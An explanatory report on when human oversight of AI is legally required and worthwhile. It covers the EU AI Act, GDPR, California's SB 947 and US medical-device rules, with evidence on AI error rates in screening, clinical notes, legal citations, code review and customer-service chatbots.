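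The number of decisions would be a better guide than the number of reported uses to how much work oversight requires. If a benefits agency uses AI to make a recommendation on each of 10,000 disability claims a year, it has 10,000 recommendations to oversee, whether it reports one use or five. OMB doesn't ask agencies to report the number of decisions on its form.

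## Uses for which the law requires a human

Most laws that require a human overseer for AI base the requirement on what the system is used for and whom it affects, and only partly on the industry. Two systems in the same bank can therefore come under different rules, while software that sorts job applications comes under the same EU rule whether a bank or a bakery uses it.

### How a use becomes high-risk in the EU

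The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including those on medical devices. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

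Only the listed uses within these areas count as high-risk, even where an area looks like a whole industry. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an insurance system as high-risk if it assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life or health cover, but not if it does the same for car or home insurance. The law firm William Fry adds that systems used only to manage claims are not high-risk under this category. Allianz's automatic processing of German pet insurance claims would therefore probably not be high-risk, while software that priced the company's health policies would be.

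A system's risk class depends on the purpose its provider, usually the developer, intends and describes in its instructions and marketing. If a provider advertises an assistant for every kind of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the assistant as high-risk. A sentence in the terms of service excluding those uses is not enough to prevent this. A company that buys an ordinary system and uses it for a high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's duties.

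Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because the system still has the same purpose. But under the US federal rules, a person's role can help keep a use out of the high-impact class.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI meant only for convenience or better performance. The Act's core requirements are unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

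The Commission published its guidelines in May 2026 as a draft for consultation. Even a final version would not be legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. A system qualifies if it has any one of four limited purposes. The draft guidelines give examples of each and of systems that go too far:

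| Exempt purpose | Example | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a written decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in completed benefit checks | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
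| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant law | Recommending an outcome for the applicant |

Providers judge whether their own systems qualify for the exemption, under the supervision of national authorities. Systems that profile people can't qualify. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or finances.

The European Commission also assesses linked systems as a whole if their joint output influences a decision about a person. An American agency could list the disability-claims software as one use or five, but under the Commission's approach it would count as a single high-risk system.

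A summary on its own can still qualify for the exemption. The draft exempts a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This condition is easily broken, because people use summaries to avoid reading long documents. If the official reads only the summary, the system may influence the decision, though the provider exempted it on the assumption that it wouldn't.

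### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
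- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. A bank could have staff monitor its credit scoring and step in when something looks wrong, an arrangement called "human on the loop". The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

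### One bank under different rules

Banking shows how finely the Act divides an industry. Under the draft guidelines, a bank's uses would probably fall into these classes:

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people who apply for mortgages | Yes | The score affects access to an essential service |
| Scoring people only for holiday loans | No | The Commission doesn't consider these loans essential |
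| Scoring companies | No | The system doesn't evaluate individuals |
| Detecting forged income statements | No | Annex III makes an exception for financial fraud |
| Summarising internal meetings | No | Annex III doesn't list this use |

The exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't cover the mortgage system, even if a loan officer makes the final decision, because scoring someone's finances is profiling. If the bank used the same system for mortgages and holiday loans, the whole system would be high-risk. A separate program that only set the interest rate would not be high-risk, even if it relied on the credit score.

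A bank's fraud detection system is outside the class if detecting fraud is its main purpose, even if the bank also uses the results to assess creditworthiness. William Fry notes that health and life insurance have no such exception. An insurer whose pricing system also detects fraud would therefore have to arrange oversight of it.

The bank's fraud system can still do serious harm. If it freezes a current account by mistake, the customer may miss a rent payment, which is likely to be worse than being refused a holiday loan. The bank has good reason to let staff reverse the freeze quickly, however the Act classifies the system.

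The classification of a meeting-summary tool can also depend on its use. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises an interview with someone applying for public benefits if the official is present and can check the summary. The same reasoning would probably cover an interview with a mortgage applicant. But a tool designed to rate each employee's contribution to meetings would fall under the Act's employment category, which covers systems that evaluate workers' performance.

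### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, regardless of when the AI Act's requirements take effect. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

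A bank can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee issue the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Britain loosened its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies can now leave most significant decisions to software, provided they tell the person affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it.

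Under these rules, a person might not get involved until somebody complains about a decision. If a British bank's software refused 10,000 loans and 100 applicants asked for human intervention, staff could leave the other 9,900 refusals unread. The rules let applicants challenge mistakes, but they won't catch the ones applicants don't recognise.

It can be hard to tell whether a decision is solely automated. The EDPS describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool's recommendations. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were making the decisions by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

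### Dismissal by algorithm in California

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies only to decisions to discipline or dismiss workers, but it does so in almost every industry. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state can't rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation, so it can apply to attendance trackers and customer ratings as well as to chatbots.

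If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the output. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the employer can't use an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact.

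Corroborating a result is more demanding than approving it, because the reviewer has to look at evidence, but that evidence can be the same data the system used. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* says that managers must back up the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews. However, under the wording quoted in the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, a reviewer can rely on either the system's data "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". If a broken scanner failed to record half of a warehouse worker's parcels, a reviewer who checked only the scanner's log would confirm the low productivity score.

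The law also doesn't define "primarily relies". An employer could say that nobody had to corroborate the score because it was only one factor among several. The National Law Review predicts litigation over this gap.

In 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill broader than SB 947 that would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, for both employees and independent contractors. Under SB 947, an employer can still let software reject a job applicant without review, unless another law prevents it. EU law will classify recruitment software as high-risk.

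### Medical software in the United States

American law on medical devices gives the human a different role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, whether a doctor can check a program's reasoning helps determine whether the program is a regulated medical device at all. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an X-ray or a heart trace.
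2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that warns a doctor of a dangerous drug combination and shows the evidence could meet all four criteria. A program that looks for tumours in mammograms fails the first, even if a radiologist checks every image.

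A program that counts as a medical device doesn't necessarily need a doctor to check each result. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allowed the sale of IDx-DR, a system that screens for an eye disease caused by diabetes without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA accepted evidence of the system's performance in place of a specialist's review. In a study of 900 patients, the system correctly identified 87.4% of those who had more than a mild form of the disease and 89.5% of those who did not.

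Other laws can still limit how a clinic uses AI. California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS. In medicine, then, whether the law requires a human depends on the kind of software, what it is for and where the clinic is.

### What a mandate can and cannot secure

A legal duty to involve a person can be worthwhile even if that person doesn't make the decisions more accurate. A dismissed worker in California will know whom to contact and can ask for a description of the data the system used. A mortgage applicant can explain a missed payment to someone who can reopen the case. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the California law as a way to prevent abuses of AI at work, which also concerns who has power over a decision.

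Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies can legitimise faulty algorithms and shift the blame for them onto front-line staff. He proposed that agencies should first have to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

An overseer may also lack the power to change anything. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that it had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Article 14 addresses this by requiring that overseers be able to override the output. But an employee who is allowed to override a credit score could still hesitate if the bank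 would blame them for a bad loan.

These objections are strongest against rules that only require someone to be present, and weaker against a right to contest a decision, provided the person who hears the complaint can change the outcome. Finding out whether reviewers catch errors requires experiments, because it can't be determined from the legal texts.

### How to test whether oversight complies

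*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. One is for an auditor to use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has adequate training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes little work, but a bank could tick every item even if its staff never notice a wrong score.

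Alternatively, the auditor could test the overseers by having them monitor the system for a set time and recording whether they detected bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the outputs correctly. An experiment could also compare several arrangements, such as different ways of explaining a score to a loan officer.

Such tests are expensive. Suppose a bank planted 20 wrong scores among real applications and its staff found 14, a detection rate of 70%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. The bank would also need to count the correct scores that staff wrongly changed, since someone who overrode every score would find all 20 errors. The result might not hold after the system is updated or the staff change.

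Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test a system against. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. In credit scoring, a bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it often can't tell whether a particular refusal was a mistake.

Harmonised standards were supposed to make compliance easier to check. Under the Act, a system that meets these standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated on 21 October 2026, these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management at AI providers, and were still developing the rest.

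Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a firm could justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible. Small firms without a compliance department might put off using AI because they can't tell what the law expects. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist for every system and adding a performance test where the checklist gives no clear answer. For the bank's mortgage scoring, a checklist could confirm that loan officers are allowed to override a score, but it would take a performance test to show whether they override the right ones.

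## What errors cost in medicine, legal work, software and customer service

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their use, but a system outside the high-risk class can still do serious harm, as when a bank's fraud software freezes the wrong account. To decide where human review is worthwhile, a firm therefore needs to know how often AI gets the task wrong, how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a person can spot it in time.

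The last question is easy to overlook, but review doesn't help if the reviewer can't see the mistake, however bad it is. The answers vary within a field, so each field below has one task with a strong case for review and one with a weak case.

### Mammograms and doctors' notes

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could reduce radiologists' workload without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening.

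In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas on the images. A radiologist read every examination, and a second radiologist read only those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the workload and the cancers found. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the cancers that screening had missed:

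| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

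Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. False alarms hardly changed, with 772 women in the AI group and 765 in the other having more tests but no cancer. Some of the extra cancers were early-stage ones that might never have caused harm, but AI-supported screening also found more invasive cancers (270, compared with 217).

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear mammogram, either before the next screening or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, according to Northeast Herald's *Fewer hidden tumors?*. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its aim. But the interval includes 1, so the true rates could be equal. The trial therefore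 does not establish the 12% cut in interval cancers reported in AusDoc's headline.

Missed cancers normally justify more review because they do severe harm, nobody can undo months of growth, and no later screening step catches them. But the trial suggests that a second radiologist adds little when the AI's score is low, because a second reading helps only if it finds something the first one missed. Even double reading misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% in the German programme, which also uses two readers.

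The case for keeping the first radiologist is much stronger. At least one radiologist read every woman's scans in the trial, so the results don't show how well AI would screen alone. Gommers, quoted in AJMC's *Change is Coming*, argues that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload. The trial cut second readings and added highlighted areas at the same time, and the highlights may have helped the single reader make up for the missing colleague. A hospital that dropped the second reading without adding the highlights could get worse results.

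Clinical notes need a different kind of check. Many doctors now use language models that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI flags something for a doctor to look at. A note-writing system produces the text itself, and the next doctor may rely on it without having met the patient.

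In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes against the consultations. The models had invented something in 1.47% of the sentences. The clinicians judged 44% of those inventions to be major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The models also left out 3.45% of what was said. These are averages over 18 set-ups, some of which did much better than others, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

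If a typical clinical note has 30 sentences, an error rate of 1.47% per sentence means an average of 0.44 invented sentences per note, or one for every two or three patients. An invented allergy could lead another doctor to withhold the best drug.

The doctor who saw the patient can correct such a sentence in seconds if they read the note while they still remember the visit. A month later, there may be no one who can tell that it is wrong. Omissions are harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to question. The case for checking a note is strong because errors are fairly frequent, some are serious, and the doctor can catch many of them quickly.

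### Invented citations and document sorting

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Language models sometimes invent these decisions, with plausible names and dates, and some lawyers have filed them without checking. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. A separate British count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

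We can't tell from these counts how often AI gets a citation wrong, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. Charlotin states on the database's page that it doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

The problem may be shrinking. The database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin mainly attributes the decline to better models. But the total has grown by 150 in the six weeks since 12 October, when Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, put it at 2,184. That is more than the fourth quarter's count, so some of the additions probably belong to earlier quarters. Later additions could make the decline look smaller.

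There is also some evidence that newer models invent fewer sources. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, in which the latest models almost never cited academic work that didn't exist. The analysis had not been peer-reviewed and did not cover court decisions.

LawDistrict, a legal-documents company, analysed 3,609 errors in US court filings. It found that 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). The last two kinds are harder to catch because a search will find the cited case, as Sugar (2026) points out in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*.

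Specialised legal research tools search a database of real decisions before they answer, which should reduce hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for such tools. Vendors have since changed their models, so those rates are probably out of date, but they are still a good reason to check the output of even those tools made for lawyers. In a 2026 case before the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, one of these tools.

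In legal work, the harm ranges from embarrassment to the loss of a case. Vaquill counted 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involved a lawyer. Only 158 of them had a monetary penalty or fee award, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, and 116 had a professional sanction. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026).

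In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He submitted more false citations after the court told him to explain the first ones. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, which ended the case, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) notes that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself.

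Before filing, a lawyer can delete a bad citation. After filing, the lawyer can withdraw the brief, but the judge and the other side have already spent time on it. Some courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the mistake sooner. In an Oregon case, the court called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support.

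Human review can miss invented cases if no reviewer looks up the citations. In Illinois, a partner at a firm of about 440 lawyers used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief, expecting other partners to review it. They did, but the lead lawyer did not see checking the cases as part of his final review, and apparently none of the other reviewers looked them up either. The other side then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support the argument. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*.

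Software can do some of this checking. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that compare AI's work with real court records. Searching those records can establish that a case exists, but someone still has to read the case to judge whether it helps the client. *Is it real or is it AI?* (Straight Arrow News) reports that the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and said that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally read and verified.

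Document sorting usually needs far less review of each output. In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, which may mean searching hundreds of thousands of emails. If AI misses one relevant email, the effect on the case is usually small, and the firm can hand the email over later.

Lawyers can also check the sorting without reading everything. Suppose the software discards 400,000 emails as irrelevant, and lawyers read a random 1,000 of them and find nothing relevant. The highest error rate $p$ that is reasonably consistent with that result (at 95% confidence) satisfies:

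$$(1 - p)^{1000} = 0.05$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.3%, so the discarded pile could still contain up to 1,200 relevant emails. The lawyers can decide whether that is acceptable or read a larger sample. Sampling works here because no single email is likely to matter much. Sampling would be a poor check on a brief, where one invented case among 58 citations can lead to a fine.

In the same job, emails that contain confidential legal advice need closer attention, because the client is entitled to keep that advice from the other side. If the software releases such an email by mistake, a court may order its return, but the opposing lawyers will still know what they read.

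### Code changes with and without a human reviewer

A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these reviews at a mid-sized software firm when its developers began producing much more code with AI. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

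| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI probably caused only part of the increase, and the study's main estimate of its effect is 1.46 times. The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of code reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers coped mostly by approving more changes without comment, and AI took over much of the rest.

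The number of pull requests without human review grew more than the fall from 89% to 68% suggests, because the total volume also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the goal, 11 had no human review. At 3.1 times the volume, 32% of 310 pull requests, or about 99, would have none, which is nine times as many.

As human review declined, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if review had been preventing a lot of obvious faults. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat too, although it fell by six points.

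The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary. The study cannot separate these explanations, because the company never removed both kinds of review. Even if the fault rate stays flat, total faults increase as output grows. Reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

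Reverts measure only the faults that somebody notices and decides to undo. Even combined with follow-up fixes, they miss some defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Security flaws are particularly likely to go unnoticed, because a vulnerable program can work perfectly until somebody attacks it.

Security flaws are common in AI-written code, at least on tasks prone to them. In 2025, Veracode, which sells tools that find such flaws, gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks, each with a safe and an unsafe solution. The models' code contained a known type of security flaw in 45% of cases. That rate can't be applied to AI-written code in general, because the tasks were more hazardous than ordinary programming.

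Two software changes can look alike in a list of pull requests, yet errors in one can be much harder to undo. If AI misspells a label on a page that only staff use, anyone can spot the mistake and a developer can fix it in a minute. If AI writes a login check that lets one customer open another's account, a developer can restore the old code just as quickly but can't restore the privacy of customers whose accounts were opened. A reviewer also needs some knowledge of security to spot the login error. There is a strong case for expert review of the login change and hardly any for the label.

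Many organisations don't seem to divide their reviewers' time this way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically about eight points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for who had contributed the code. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already below average in early 2024, at about 50%, so AI is not the only reason it is low.

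Reviewers don't reliably give more scrutiny to changes from people who know the code less well, either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. Pull requests from contributors with little stake in the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although these contributors are less likely to know what a change might break.

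The company that He and colleagues studied eventually let some code changes through with AI review and automatic approval. The researchers recommend that firms decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A rule based on what a change can damage would send a change to a login check to a person and let a change to a label through. If a firm leaves the choice to overloaded reviewers, they may approve both without comment.

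### Chatbot answers that customers act on

In live customer service, the customer reads the AI's answer as soon as it appears. An Allstate claims agent can check a drafted email before sending it, but having a person approve every chat message would remove most of the benefit of using a chatbot. Firms therefore rely largely on escalation, in which the system hands the conversation to a person when it can't answer or when the customer asks for one.

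Salesforce, which sells business software, reported in February 2025 that the AI agent on its help website had handled about 380,000 conversations since the previous October. It said the agent resolved 84% of them and 2% needed a human. That leaves 14%, or about 53,000 conversations, that ended with neither a resolution nor a handover. Some of these customers may have found the answer elsewhere, and others may have given up. The figures come from a company promoting its product, and they are old for a technology that changes this fast.

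The escalation rate falls when the AI answers more questions correctly, but also when it gives wrong answers confidently or makes a human hard to reach. A firm that used the 2% to judge how much oversight it needed could conclude that it needed very few staff, even if many of the "resolved" customers had received wrong information.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

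Nothing in that conversation would have triggered an escalation, because the chatbot gave an answer and Moffatt was satisfied enough to book his flights. The correct policy was on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason he should have known to trust one page over the other. He discovered the mistake only when he asked for the refund.

The sum was small, and the airline could repay it. But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, and few people will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. An error is even less likely to come to light when the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no reduction exists, because the customer may never apply and then will have no refusal to complain about.

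The case for human oversight is therefore strong for questions about refunds and eligibility, though a person needn't approve each message. An airline could have its chatbot show the exact text of the policy and have a person confirm any promise of money. Staff could also compare a sample of past answers with the policy to catch repeated mistakes that no customer has complained about.

The case for human review is weak when a customer asks a chatbot where a parcel is. The chatbot can take the answer from the courier's records, and a customer who is told the parcel will arrive on Tuesday will know by Wednesday whether that was right. A wrong answer might make the customer waste a day waiting at home, but that is seldom serious enough to justify paying a person to check every reply.

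### The four fields, task by task

Acceptance rates in the MIT study were higher for healthcare practitioners' tasks than for legal ones, but a hospital or law firm couldn't use either average to decide which outputs to check. The last column below gives a judgement of how strong the case is for having a person check every output. Where the case is weak, checking a sample may still make sense.

| Task | How often AI errs | Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Can a person spot it in time? | Case for checking every output |
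|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine:** AI-written consultation note | Inventions in 1.47% of sentences in one study | Sometimes serious | Yes, until someone acts on it | Often, if the doctor reads it soon | Strong |
| **Medicine:** second reading of a low-score mammogram | AI-supported screening missed about a fifth of cancers overall | Severe | No | A second reader seems to add little | Weak |
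| **Legal work:** citations in a court filing | Unknown; 17% to 33% of answers in older tests of research tools | From a small fine to a lost case | Easily before filing, only partly after | Yes, by looking up and reading each case | Strong |
| **Legal work:** discarding irrelevant emails | A sample can show this | Usually small | Usually | Yes, in a sample | Weak |
| **Software:** change to a login check | Flaws in 45% of code in a test of hazardous tasks | Stolen data | The code, but not the theft | Yes, with knowledge of security | Strong |
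| **Software:** label on an internal page | Not measured | Trivial | Yes | Yes, by anyone | Weak |
| **Customer service:** promise of a refund | Not measured | Lost money, perhaps for many customers | Yes, if the mistake comes to light | Rarely by the customer; staff can compare it with the policy | Strong |
| **Customer service:** location of a parcel | Not measured | Inconvenience | Mostly | The customer soon finds out | Weak |

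## Whether a human reviewer improves the result

Having a person check consultation notes or legal citations makes sense only if the person catches mistakes without making correct work worse. Experiments can test this by comparing how well people and an AI system do a task separately and together.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of them used older kinds of AI rather than language models. They supplied 370 effect sizes, which put measures such as accuracy and quality on a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

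$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score together} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are directly relevant to human review.

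### Compared with the person or with the AI

One of the experiments shows how both results can be true. People did several tasks with the help of an AI system's predictions. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same each time, but people were much better at one task than another:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the AI |
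|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

In the hotel review task, people using the AI were more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also poor at judging when to overrule it. In the bird task, people were better than the AI and seem to have overruled it at the right times.

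The other experiments followed the same pattern. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

The right comparison depends on what a firm is deciding. An insurer deciding whether to give its claims handlers an AI system should compare the joint result with the handlers' own work. If it already has the system and is deciding whether the handlers should check it, it should compare the joint result with the AI's work alone. The 0.64 shows only that AI helps people, though a vendor could quote it as proof that a human in the loop works.

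The kind of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), but this gain is uncertain because it rests on only 34 effect sizes and the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant, which suggests that an insurer's staff may add more by improving AI-written letters than by approving or refusing claims.

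The experiments differed so much that their average result poorly predicts the result at any one firm. Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so a reviewer can lower the average and still be worth having, for example by introducing minor errors into five sentences but preventing one wrongful refusal of an insurance claim for a burnt-out house.

### Experiments with generative AI

The overall pattern is the same for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Without the outliers, it shrinks to −0.20.

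AI agents did nearly all the work for this update, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and warn that the agents may have missed or misread studies.

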